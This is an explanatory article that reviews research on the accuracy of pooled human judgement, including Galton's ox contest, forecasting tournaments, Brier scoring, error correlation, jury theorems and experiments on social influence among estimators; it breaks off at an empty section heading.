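# Does the accuracy of pooled human judgement depend on continuous data sharing?

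## What do pooled judgement and continuous data sharing mean?

Pooled judgement combines many people's estimates, forecasts or observations into a single figure, usually some kind of average. That figure is often closer to the truth than most of the individual judgements. The standard early example is a competition at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (1907). Visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and "dressing", and the best guesses won prizes. Galton discarded thirteen defective or illegible cards and took the median of the remaining 787 guesses as the crowd's opinion. The median was 1,207 lb, which was 9 lb (0.8%) above the actual dressed weight of 1,198 lb.

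Those figures are slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 lb and the true weight was 1,197 lb, an error of 11 lb. Galton's draft contained a sum that did not add up, and he corrected the wrong number. The mean guess, which Galton reported only after a reader wrote to *Nature* about it, was 1,197 lb, the same as the true weight. That exact match is partly luck, and the median's 11 lb error is probably the better guide to how accurate such a crowd can be. Half of the guesses fell outside the range from 1,162 to 1,236 lb, and by Galton's table of percentiles only about one competitor in ten came closer than the median.

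How far this result generalises depends on who the 787 entrants were. Galton thought the average competitor was about as fit to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that such contests were popular in Cornwall, and that he suspected the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and estimated the meat on live animals for their trade. He was arguing from Cornish shows, and the Plymouth cards did not record occupations, so nobody can now settle the point. His objection is still a reason not to treat the ox contest as proof that any crowd can estimate accurately.

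The ox-judging contest that Galton studied needed very little communication, since each competitor submitted a single estimate. Galton called the judgements "uninfluenced by oratory and the like", though he also supposed that some competitors used whatever information they could pick up, so they probably talked to some extent. The accuracy of the pooled estimate did not depend on any arrangement for them to do so.

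### What "sharing" can mean

The question of whether pooled accuracy depends on sharing data has three possible meanings, and the evidence suggests different answers depending on which is meant.

In the simplest sense, sharing data means contributing an answer to the pool, as the people who guessed the ox's weight did. Pooled judgement trivially depends on sharing in this sense, because there is no pooled estimate without contributions.

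A stronger sense is exchange, in which contributors see or discuss each other's answers before giving their final one. The Good Judgment Project, a university research team that recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events, put some of them into online groups of up to 25 people. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes members giving reasons for their forecasts, criticising each other's and sharing news articles. The project also tried a more limited form of exchange, in which people worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. Researchers have long argued about exchange, because independent errors tend to cancel out in an average, but people who talk may start to make the same errors. *Collective Intelligence*, a research summary from the University of Pennsylvania's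 Network Dynamics Group, describes that kind of herding but adds that some network structures may improve a group's accuracy.

The remaining sense is repeated contribution or exchange over time, as in a live traffic map. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) explains that phones with the right settings send back their speed, and that the company continuously combines the speeds of thousands of phones to give drivers a picture of traffic on the roads. Similarly, when a person replaces an earlier forecast with a new one, this is usually called updating.

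Exchange and repetition are different, though they are easy to confuse because a busy online forum involves both. A committee that talks for an hour and then votes has exchange but no repetition. The traffic map has constant repetition and almost no exchange. A driver who sees a jam on the screen may turn off the road, but the phone keeps sending its speed, and seeing other people's speeds does not bias that reading. "Continuous sharing" means that either contribution or exchange goes on without planned breaks. Both did in a 2018 contest held by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA invited outsiders to forecast world events and gave them a continuously updated stream of a crowd's forecasts to work from.

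### Fixed and moving targets

Whether it helps to ask people again depends mostly on whether the thing they are judging changes. The ox's dressed weight was fixed, so a guess made in the morning was just as accurate in the afternoon. If the organisers had asked the same 787 people every hour, they would probably have collected much the same numbers.

In forecasts of events, by contrast, the outcome is either yes or no, but the best probability anyone can give changes with the evidence. On 1 September 2011 the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that the best forecasters began at roughly 20%, which is about how often such things happen in a four-month period, and lowered the figure as quiet weeks went by. On 11 December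 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The low December forecasts scored terribly, but they were reasonable on the day people made them, as the 20% had been in September.

Forecasts normally become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found a steady rise in average accuracy across all the questions that lasted at least twelve weeks in a later IARPA tournament. They give two reasons. On some questions, possibilities drop out, as when each round of the playoffs leaves fewer baseball teams that can win the World Series. On others, information builds up, as when a sudden shortage pushes up a commodity's price.

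The speed of traffic on a road itself changes over time. When a phone stops sending data, its last reading shows only how fast traffic was moving at that moment, say ten past eight, whereas a forecaster who stops updating still leaves an answer to the same question, only a less informed one. The map can still show an estimate without many live signals because, according to Google, its predictions then rely more on historical data.

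The accuracy of pooled judgement does not in general depend on continuous data sharing. A single round of contributions can be very accurate when what is being judged stays fixed. When it changes, fresh contributions are needed at a rate that depends on how fast it changes, which is often much less than continuous. Separately, exchange between contributors improves accuracy in some set-ups and reduces it in others. Neither more contributions nor more exchange will average away an error that most contributors share.

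### Where the evidence comes from

Three bodies of research bear on the question. The first, estimation experiments, resembles the ox contest under controlled conditions. Researchers ask people to estimate a quantity whose true value the researchers already know, and they decide who sees whose answers. These experiments are the cleanest test of how sharing answers affects accuracy, but because the quantity doesn't change, we can learn little from them about how estimates go out of date.

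Participatory sensing lies at the other end, with targets that move all the time and contributors who may do nothing except carry a phone. Burke, Estrin and colleagues introduced the idea in *Participatory sensing* as a network of everyday mobile devices that the public and professionals use to gather, analyse and share local knowledge. Some of these networks are now very large. Lau (2020) reported in *Google Maps 101* that people drive over a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps. Contributing repeatedly takes the phone's owner almost no effort, and the harder problem is whether the people who send data resemble those who do not.

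Forecasting platforms fall in between, and they supply much of the evidence on updating. Prediction polls ask people for probabilities, let them update and combine the answers by formula. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Much of what researchers know about both comes from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme of four yearly tournaments that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed on the same questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to elicit and combine their answers, and the team whose probabilities came closest to what happened won.

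The Good Judgment Project won its forecasting tournament every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), by the end of the second year the project's best pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. They beat the other teams by 40%, and they beat the simple average of a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%.

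For the question of sharing, the project's design matters more than its victories. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions, which combined three training options (none or one of two kinds of lesson) with three levels of exchange (working alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts, or joining a team). Another 653 people traded in a prediction market. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update as often as they wished. Exchange was therefore an experimental treatment, but forecasters chose how often to update, so a link between frequent updating and accuracy may partly reflect the kind of person who updates often.

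Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how much each method improved accuracy. Collaborative teams and prediction markets added roughly 10% over people working alone. Training added about as much, as did recruiting and keeping better forecasters. Better formulas for combining the forecasts added about 35% over an unweighted average. These are the winning team's own estimates, but if they are even roughly right, exchange between forecasters mattered less than how the researchers combined the forecasts afterwards.

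The volunteers were an unusual group. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests, and 83% were men. Their data stayed in use long after the tournament because IARPA (2017) announced their release to the public. Himmelstein and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of how to measure forecasting skill both relied on the same Good Judgment data. Agreement between papers that share data is weaker support than it looks. Himmelstein and colleagues took their own data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the follow-up tournament that IARPA launched in 2017. It assigned forecasters to three research groups at random, so no group could win by recruiting better ones.

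### How to score a probability

Galton could measure the crowd's error in pounds. A 70% forecast is harder to score because the event either happens or does not. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

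The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to hedge or play the system by stating something other than what they believed. Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome achieves this. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

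Brier scores are reported on two scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, "rain" as well as "no rain". For yes-or-no questions this gives exactly double the score on the other scale, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows. On the original scale, the worst score is 2 and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The Good Judgment Project used this scale, and its public successor, Good Judgment Open, still does. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives a score of 0.18 for a 70% forecast that comes true, compared with 0.09 on the other scale. Percentage comparisons between forecasters are the same on either scale.

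Scoring is also harder when the target changes over time. Good Judgment Open scores each forecaster every day, carries the last forecast forward until the person replaces it, and averages the daily scores, so someone who forecasts once and leaves continues to be scored on an old forecast. Someone who joins late is scored only on the later, easier days. In the Good Judgment Project's second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 on the doubled scale in a question's first week, hardly better than answering 50% throughout, and 0.26 in its last week. To correct for this, Good Judgment Open compares each person's score with the crowd's median score on the same days.

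One component of accuracy in this sense is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that rain fell on only half of the occasions when the forecast was 80% or more. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would have scored 0.42 on the doubled scale, against 0.19 for the real forecasts, which distinguished wet periods from dry ones.

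Mellers, Ungar and colleagues sorted their volunteers' forecasts into probability bands and found good calibration overall, with some overconfidence. Calibration was worst for forecasts of 100%. Those made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the final fifth. The researchers attributed this to a lack of updating.

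## Why does pooling reduce error, and where does the gain stop?

Averaging reduces error because people miss in different directions. Suppose one visitor to Galton's ox contest guessed 40 lb too high and another guessed 30 lb too low. The mean of the two guesses would be 5 lb too high. If both had guessed too high, by 40 and 30 lb, the mean would have been 35 lb too high, the same as their average error. The gain from pooling therefore depends on how independent people's errors are.

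### The error of an average

Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has two parts. One is a bias, b, that everyone shares on every question, such as guessing 5 lb too high. The other varies between people and questions, and averages zero in the long run. Let s² be the variance (average squared size) of this varying part, and let r be the correlation between any two people's varying parts. When r is 0, one person's varying error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1 the two are identical.

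The error of the mean is b plus the average of the n varying parts. To get the expected squared error, square that sum. The cross term disappears because the varying parts average zero, which leaves b² plus the expected square of the average varying part. Squaring a sum of n terms gives n products of a term with itself, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's terms, each worth rs². Dividing by n² gives:

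expected squared error of the mean = b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

This rearranges to b² + rs² + (1 − r)s²/n, and only the last term shrinks as the crowd grows. In the table, b is 0 and s² is 100, so a typical person's estimate is off by about 10 units.

| Contributors | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 36 | 84 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 82 |
| 100 | 1 | 20.8 | 80.2 |
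| No limit | 0 | 20 | 80 |

With independent errors, ten people bring the expected squared error down to 10 and a hundred bring it down to 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, ten people bring it down to 28 and a hundred to 20.8. Adding more people never brings it below 20, which five independent people would reach. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula, in which n people whose errors have correlation r are as accurate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people are as accurate as 4.8 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated such ceilings on the equivalent number of independent people for normally distributed errors and described them as remarkably low.

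A bias b of 5 adds 25 to every figure in the table, whether there is one contributor or a million. On a single question nobody can distinguish bias from correlated error, because in both cases the crowd is wrong. The difference matters over many questions, because an organiser who finds that a crowd always guesses 5 lb too high can subtract 5 lb next time. This correction does not work for a shared error that is too high on one question and too low on the next.

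A reader survey that asked for a distance shows how easily a bias can go unnoticed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, the average respondent's first guess was 918 km out, and an equation for how the error shrinks with crowd size implied that the average guess of all 8 billion people on Earth would be within 50 km. But the equation relied on the assumption that an infinite crowd would be exactly right, which the survey's author had not tested. If the usual map projection distorted the distance by 100 km, people who read the map perfectly would all be 100 km out, and so would their average. Even the 50 km figure suggests some shared error, since independent and unbiased errors of about 918 km would average out to roughly ten metres over 8 billion people.

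### Shared errors without any contact

Contributors can share errors without having met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because they do not influence one another. Jurors who vote by secret ballot have still heard the same witnesses and may have sat in the same hot courtroom. If a witness lies convincingly, many of them will go wrong together. Similarly, twelve doctors who read the same faulty laboratory report will share its error even if they never discuss it, but they would mostly avoid this if each ran a separate test. Exchange can add to shared error, but preventing it does not remove errors caused by common evidence or conditions.

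The best type of contributor therefore depends on the size of the crowd. Suppose that one type of forecaster makes errors with a variance of 50 and a correlation of 0.8 with those of others of the same type, perhaps because they all trained at the same place and use the same model. A second type has a variance of 100 but a correlation of only 0.2. A single forecaster of the first type has half the expected squared error of one of the second. When forecasts are averaged, three of the first type still have a slightly lower expected squared error (43.3 against 46.7), but four of the second type beat four of the first (40 against 42.5), and the gap is wider with ten of each (28 against 41). *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives the general rule for mixed groups, which is that the most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors have the lowest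 covariance (rs² in the formula) should dominate in a large one. For large groups, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* finds that diversity trades off linearly against accuracy.

Correlation can also be negative, meaning that one person tends to guess too high when another guesses too low. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) concludes that a crowd outperforms its members by most when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible. The best person to add is then the one who differs most from the others. If two people's errors had equal variances and a correlation of −1, averaging their judgements would cancel the varying errors completely. A large crowd cannot come near that correlation, because if A's errors are opposite to both B's and C's, B's and C's errors must resemble each other. The lowest possible average correlation between pairs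 in a group of n people is −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.01 for a hundred people.

### Does more diversity mean less error?

Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of slides by a University of Michigan social scientist, states an identity that people often cite as proof that diverse crowds are more accurate:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared distance between the mean estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each estimate and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the mean. If the truth is 100 and three people say 90, 105 and 120, the mean is 105 and the crowd error is 25. The individual errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The squared distances from the mean are 225, 0 and 225, so the diversity is 150. The crowd error equals the average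 individual error minus the diversity, 175 − 150 = 25.

The identity holds for any set of numbers, including estimates that people copied from each other. Each person's error is the difference between the estimate and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because differences from a mean add up to zero. For the ox contest, Page gives a crowd error of 0.6, an average individual error of 2,956.0 and a diversity of 2,955.4, all in squared pounds. A typical competitor was therefore about 54 lb out, and the mean was less than a pound out. The crowd error would be zero with the corrected weight, but Page presumably used Galton's published figures.

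A more diverse crowd would not necessarily have done better, although *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that some people read the identity that way. Diversity cannot change while everything else stays the same. If the three people say 75, 105 and 135 instead, diversity rises from 150 to 600, but average individual error rises from 175 to 625, and the crowd error is still 25. If they say 90, 105 and 150, diversity is 650, average individual error is 875 and the crowd error rises to 225. If all three give the true value of 100, there is no diversity and no error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to Page's own advocacy of diversity, arguing that the identity gives little guidance unless individual ability is held fixed.

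The correlation formula is more useful here because it separates two sources of spread that Page's diversity term combines. People's estimates can spread out because each person is less accurate (a larger s²) or because their errors are less alike (a smaller r), and only the second reliably reduces the crowd's error.

The identity guarantees that the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, since diversity cannot be negative, but the crowd can still be far from the truth. Suppose everybody has a bias of 20 and a variance of 100. A randomly chosen member then has an expected squared error of 500, and the mean of a hundred members with otherwise independent errors has 401, so it is still about 20 units out. Davis-Stober and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the original researchers had manipulated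 the betting information to increase people's bias. The crowd was not especially accurate, but it beat its individual members in every version of the experiment. Many reports about wise crowds show only that the crowd did better than its members, not that it was close to the truth.

### Majority votes

When the answer is yes or no, a majority vote replaces the mean. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the basic result in 1785. Suppose each juror has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. With three jurors, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 jurors and about 98% with 101, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows further.

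The result reverses when jurors are right less than half the time, so adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each juror has a 40% chance of being right, the majority verdict is right about 25% of the time with 11 jurors and about 2% with 101.

Condorcet's theorem assumes that jurors are both independent and competent, and these assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Jurors' errors may be independent once we hold fixed everything they have in common, including what the witnesses said. But what they have in common will sometimes mislead them, and then most of them will be wrong. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry therefore rejects as untenable the idea that huge groups become infallible, and describes a later version of the theorem in which larger groups are more accurate but still make mistakes.

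Suppose the evidence is sound in 80% of trials, where each juror is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each juror is right only 30% of the time. A single juror is right in 62% of all trials, and a jury of 11 in about 75%. Accuracy approaches 80% as the jury grows but can't exceed it, because a very large jury is nearly always right when the evidence is sound and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. This limit is the yes-or-no counterpart of the floor in the table above.

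Larger groups can be less accurate than small ones. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos argue that expert groups face a mixture of tasks, most of them easy and a few surprisingly difficult, such as elections with unexpected outcomes (2018 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?*, 2018). If people are right 90% of the time on four questions out of five and 40% of the time on the fifth, one person is right 80% of the time overall, a majority of five about 86%, and a majority of 101 only about 80%. A majority of five is already right on 99% of the easy questions, so extra voters add almost nothing there, and on the hard questions they make a wrong majority more likely. The later jury theorem rules out this decline by assuming that people do worse than chance by a given margin no more often than they do better by the same margin.

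### How much do real crowds gain from size?

The gain from pooling is large in some tasks. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment by Gordon in which 200 people ranked ten items by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, and the pooled ranking had a correlation of 0.94.

Economic forecasters gain much less from pooling. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has had about 40 participants since 1990. For each quarter from late 1968 to mid-2023, they drew 30,000 random groups of every size from 1 to 20 and recorded the squared error of each group's average forecast. At the shortest horizon, the average of five economic growth forecasts had 84% of the expected squared error of a single forecast, and the average of fifteen had 82%.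 For inflation the figures were 66% and 61%.

These results match correlations between forecasters' errors of about 0.80 for growth and 0.58 for inflation. By the formula, averaging an unlimited number of such forecasters would be as accurate as averaging 1.25 independent forecasters for growth and 1.7 for inflation. Diebold and colleagues attribute the correlation to overlapping information, since professional economists all have much the same data. Their method assumes that forecast errors average zero, so any lasting bias the forecasters share counts towards the correlation. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) tested forecasts from the same survey and concluded that they do not scatter symmetrically around the true value.

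Real forecasters have unequal variances and correlations, but Diebold and colleagues show that the formula holds exactly when averaged over all possible groups of a given size, with s² as the forecasters' average variance and r as their average covariance divided by that variance. On average, k forecasters therefore achieve a fraction 1 − 1/k of all the improvement that averaging can offer. Five forecasters get 80% of it and ten get 90%, whatever they are forecasting, though the total improvement available differs from one subject to another.

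Diebold and colleagues conclude that 5 to 10 representative forecasters capture most of the gain. The forecasters need to be representative because the figures are averages over many random panels, and one panel of five may be much worse than another. A larger panel helps partly by reducing the risk of an unlucky choice.

Two analyses of Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events, found a similar pattern with a more varied crowd. Charles Dillon's *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, from Rethink Priorities, covers 626 yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year. Dillon used the site's median forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, so that late news would not make the questions with more forecasters look more accurately predicted. Each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower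 (lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

Comparing popular questions with unpopular ones can mislead, because if people prefer easy questions, the crowd will look more accurate on popular ones even if the number of forecasters makes no difference. Dillon therefore also followed individual questions as forecasters arrived. On 163 questions that ended up with between 32 and 90 forecasters, the average score improved from 0.236 with two forecasters to 0.197 with eight, 0.193 with sixteen and 0.179 with thirty-two. But the thirty-second forecaster arrives later than the second and may have seen more news, so this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of adding forecasters. Dillon concluded that he would trust a forecast from 10 people about as much as one from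 30.

In *More Is Probably More*, Nikos Bosse, writing as nikos (2023), took questions with at least 150 early forecasters, drew thousands of random samples of 5, 10, 20 or more of them, and scored the median forecast of each sample. He compared samples within the same question, so differences in difficulty between popular and less popular questions don't affect the results. Larger samples scored better on average, and the variation in scores between samples fell sharply until samples reached about 30 people. Going from 100 to 200 forecasters brought almost as large a percentage improvement as going from 10 to 20.

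That last result is hard to reconcile with the formula, under which going from 100 to 200 forecasters should reduce the squared error by only a tenth as much as going from 10 to 20. The most likely explanation, which Bosse himself raises, is that people forecast at different times, and a small sample often misses the most recent forecasts, which tend to be better. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight. Some of the apparent gain from adding forecasters thus comes from including more recent forecasts, and Bosse thought that his method slightly overstated the gain. He also warned that recruiting new people, for instance by advertising a question on social media, may bring in forecasters unlike the existing ones, which resampling the existing crowd cannot capture.

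The Metaculus scores also have a floor that doesn't depend on the crowd's quality. The expected Brier score includes a p(1 − p) term that is the same for all contributors, so adding more of them cannot reduce it.

### What the gain requires

Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016), in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments*, call this kind of improvement error-damping. The contributors' errors must be partly independent, but they don't need to share information with one another, since one person can average their answers afterwards. If the quantity being estimated is fixed, they don't need to answer repeatedly either. A second answer from the same person will usually improve the average less than an answer from someone new, because it repeats much of the first answer's error.

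Hastie and colleagues distinguish error-damping from information-pooling, in which people combine facts that none of them holds in full. They asked University of Chicago students how many stations the city's elevated railway had. Two students who each know a different line well can add up their stations if they talk, but averaging their separate guesses at the total may leave most of that knowledge unused.

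## Does it help when contributors see each other's answers?

Averaging works without any contact between contributors, and researchers have reported that contact can make the result better or worse. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies measure the accuracy of individuals and others measure the accuracy of the pooled estimate. People who see each other's answers usually become more accurate as individuals, because most of those who move towards the average are moving towards a better estimate than their own. The pooled estimate changes much less, and it can improve or worsen. It tends to improve when accurate people have more influence than inaccurate ones, or when people exchange reasons as well as numbers.

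### Less diversity, more confidence

The best-known warning against letting contributors see each other's answers comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated each student in a separate cubicle, and asked six questions whose answers the students could guess but were unlikely to know, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Students answered each question five times and earned money each time they came within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers. On two questions they learned nothing about the rest of the group, on two they saw the group's mean after each round, and on two they saw all 12 members' answers from every round so far. Students could not talk to each other and were not paid for agreeing.

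Students' answers converged when they could see each other's answers and hardly converged when they could not, but the groups' pooled error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues measured that error with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers and so limits the effect of wild guesses. For example, when students estimated the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006, which was 198, a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary mean of the first answers up to 838, while the geometric mean was 174.

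Seeing each other's answers did not make the students' pooled estimate worse, although people often cite the experiment as if it had. The error fell slightly, especially when students saw the group's mean. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to their choice of questions. The geometric mean of the first answers was too low on all six, and the ordinary mean was too high, so students who moved towards the mean they saw pulled the geometric mean up towards the truth.

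Lorenz and colleagues found that sharing answers made their spread a less reliable guide to how far to trust a group. Suppose a government asks 12 advisers for a figure and sorts the replies from lowest to highest. The study's scoring method would give the group 6 points if the truth lay between the two middle replies, fewer the further out it lay, and 0 if it lay outside the whole range. Groups that exchanged answers scored about one point lower than groups that did not. Their answers clustered more tightly, and the truth was more often near the edge of the cluster.

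Students also rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after their first and last answers. Confidence rose more with exchange than without it, even though the groups had not become significantly more accurate. A group that reaches agreement through exchange may therefore feel more confident, and seem so to outsiders, without being more accurate.

The students' individual answers did become more accurate on average. Crowd error equals average individual error minus diversity, so if diversity falls and crowd error stays the same, average individual error must have fallen by the same amount. Becker's 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports that another researcher's later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. Individual error also fell in other experiments. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes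 a set of guessing games in which people in groups of six estimated proportions. Their median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after they first saw the others' answers, and to 9.8 after the second time.

### Equal and unequal influence

In the Zurich groups, everyone could see everyone else's answers. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked whether the pattern of who sees whom matters. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. Participants looked at a picture and estimated, for example, how many sweets were in a jar or what percentage of a crowd wore hats. They answered once alone and then revised their answers twice.

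The researchers assigned the groups at random to three conditions. In decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and everyone had the same number of links. In centralised groups, one randomly chosen person was at the centre of a star network, and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. People in the control groups had the same chances to revise but did not see anyone else's answers. The table gives the average error of each group's mean, in units of the standard deviation of people's first answers to that question.

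| Condition | Error of the mean, first answers | Error of the mean, final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, central answer pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, central answer pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control (no exchange) | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 decentralised groups. Individual error in those groups fell by 23%, compared with 3% in the control groups, so exchange again helped individuals more than it helped the pooled estimate. The mean improved even though diversity fell by 43%, about as much as in the centralised groups, so a loss of diversity does not by itself show that exchange has harmed a crowd.

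An error of 0.70 is large for the mean of 40 answers. If people's errors had been independent and unbiased, the mean would typically have been off by only about 0.15. Nearly all of the 0.70 must have been error that people had in common, and exchanging answers removed roughly a tenth of it.

The centralised groups as a whole became neither more nor less accurate. Their results depended on where the central person's first answer lay. The experimenters could not have fixed this by putting a good estimator at the centre, because people's errors on one kind of question were almost uncorrelated with their errors on another (correlations of 0.03 to 0.04). Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing crowd accuracy.

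### The averaging model

A simple model explains how people who only swap numbers can reduce an error that they share. Morris DeGroot, a statistician, published it in 1974. In each round, everyone's new answer is a weighted average of their own last answer and the mean of the answers they can see:

new answer = a × own answer + (1 − a) × mean of the others' answers

The self-weight, a, measures stubbornness. It is 1 for someone who ignores the others' answers and 0 for someone who adopts the average of those answers. More than 80% of the revisions that Becker and colleagues observed fit a self-weight between 0 and 1. Among those, the average was 0.63 for the first revision and 0.74 for the second.

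Suppose the true value is 100 and three people who can all see each other's answers say 60, 100 and 170. Their mean is 110. The person who said 100 gives their own answer a weight of 0.8, and the other two give theirs a weight of 0.5. The person who said 60 sees answers of 100 and 170, which average 135, and moves to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 135 = 97.5.

| First answer | Self-weight | After one round | After many rounds |
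|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 97.5 | 106.7 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 103 | 106.7 |
| 170 | 0.5 | 125 | 106.7 |
| Mean: 110 | | 108.5 | 106.7 |

The group settles on 106.7 because a weighted sum of the three answers stays the same in every round. With multipliers of 2, 5 and 2, the sum is 960 at the start (120 + 500 + 340) and still 960 after one round (195 + 515 + 250). When all three people agree on a number x, 9x must equal 960, so x is 106.7. Each person's multiplier is 1/(1 − a), where a is their self-weight, which gives 2 for a self-weight of 0.5 and 5 for a self-weight of 0.8. The accurate person moves least, so the group settles nearer to that person's answer than the plain average is. If all three had the same self-weight, the multipliers would be equal and the group would settle on its original mean of 110.

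The example also shows why individuals improve more than the pooled answer. After one round, the average distance between a person's answer and the truth falls from 36.7 to 10.2, although the accurate person becomes slightly less accurate. The error of the mean falls only from 10 to 8.5.

A central person who is wrong can reverse the improvement. If the person who said 170 is in the middle, the other two see only that answer, and the person in the middle sees the mean of theirs. With the same self-weights as before, the answers after one round are 115, 114 and 125, with a mean of 118, and the group eventually settles at 118.2. The accurate person is as stubborn as before, but a person's multiplier also depends on how many people they are linked to, so it is now 4 for the person in the middle and still 2 and 5 for the others.

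The person in the middle doesn't need to be accurate to help. If the person who said 60 were in the middle instead, the group would settle at 98.2. An answer of 60 is 40 units from the truth, but both are below the mean of 110, so it pulls the group in the right direction.

The model predicts an improvement in decentralised groups only if accurate people revise their answers less than others do. In the 2017 experiment they did, though the difference was small. Among people whose first answers were equally far from the answers they saw from others, those with larger errors tended to make larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.25. The group's mean answer improved most on the questions where this correlation was strongest.

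Seeing each other's answers doesn't always make a group more accurate. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) ran a much larger experiment in which 100 groups of 20 people exchanged only numbers. The mean became more accurate in 45% of the groups, which is not statistically distinguishable from half. It tended to improve where the more accurate people were also more stubborn, and to get worse where they were not. Becker had argued in his dissertation that the Zurich groups were too small to detect the gain from exchange. This later study, which he led, suggests that there may be no gain on many kinds of question.

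### Choosing whom to follow

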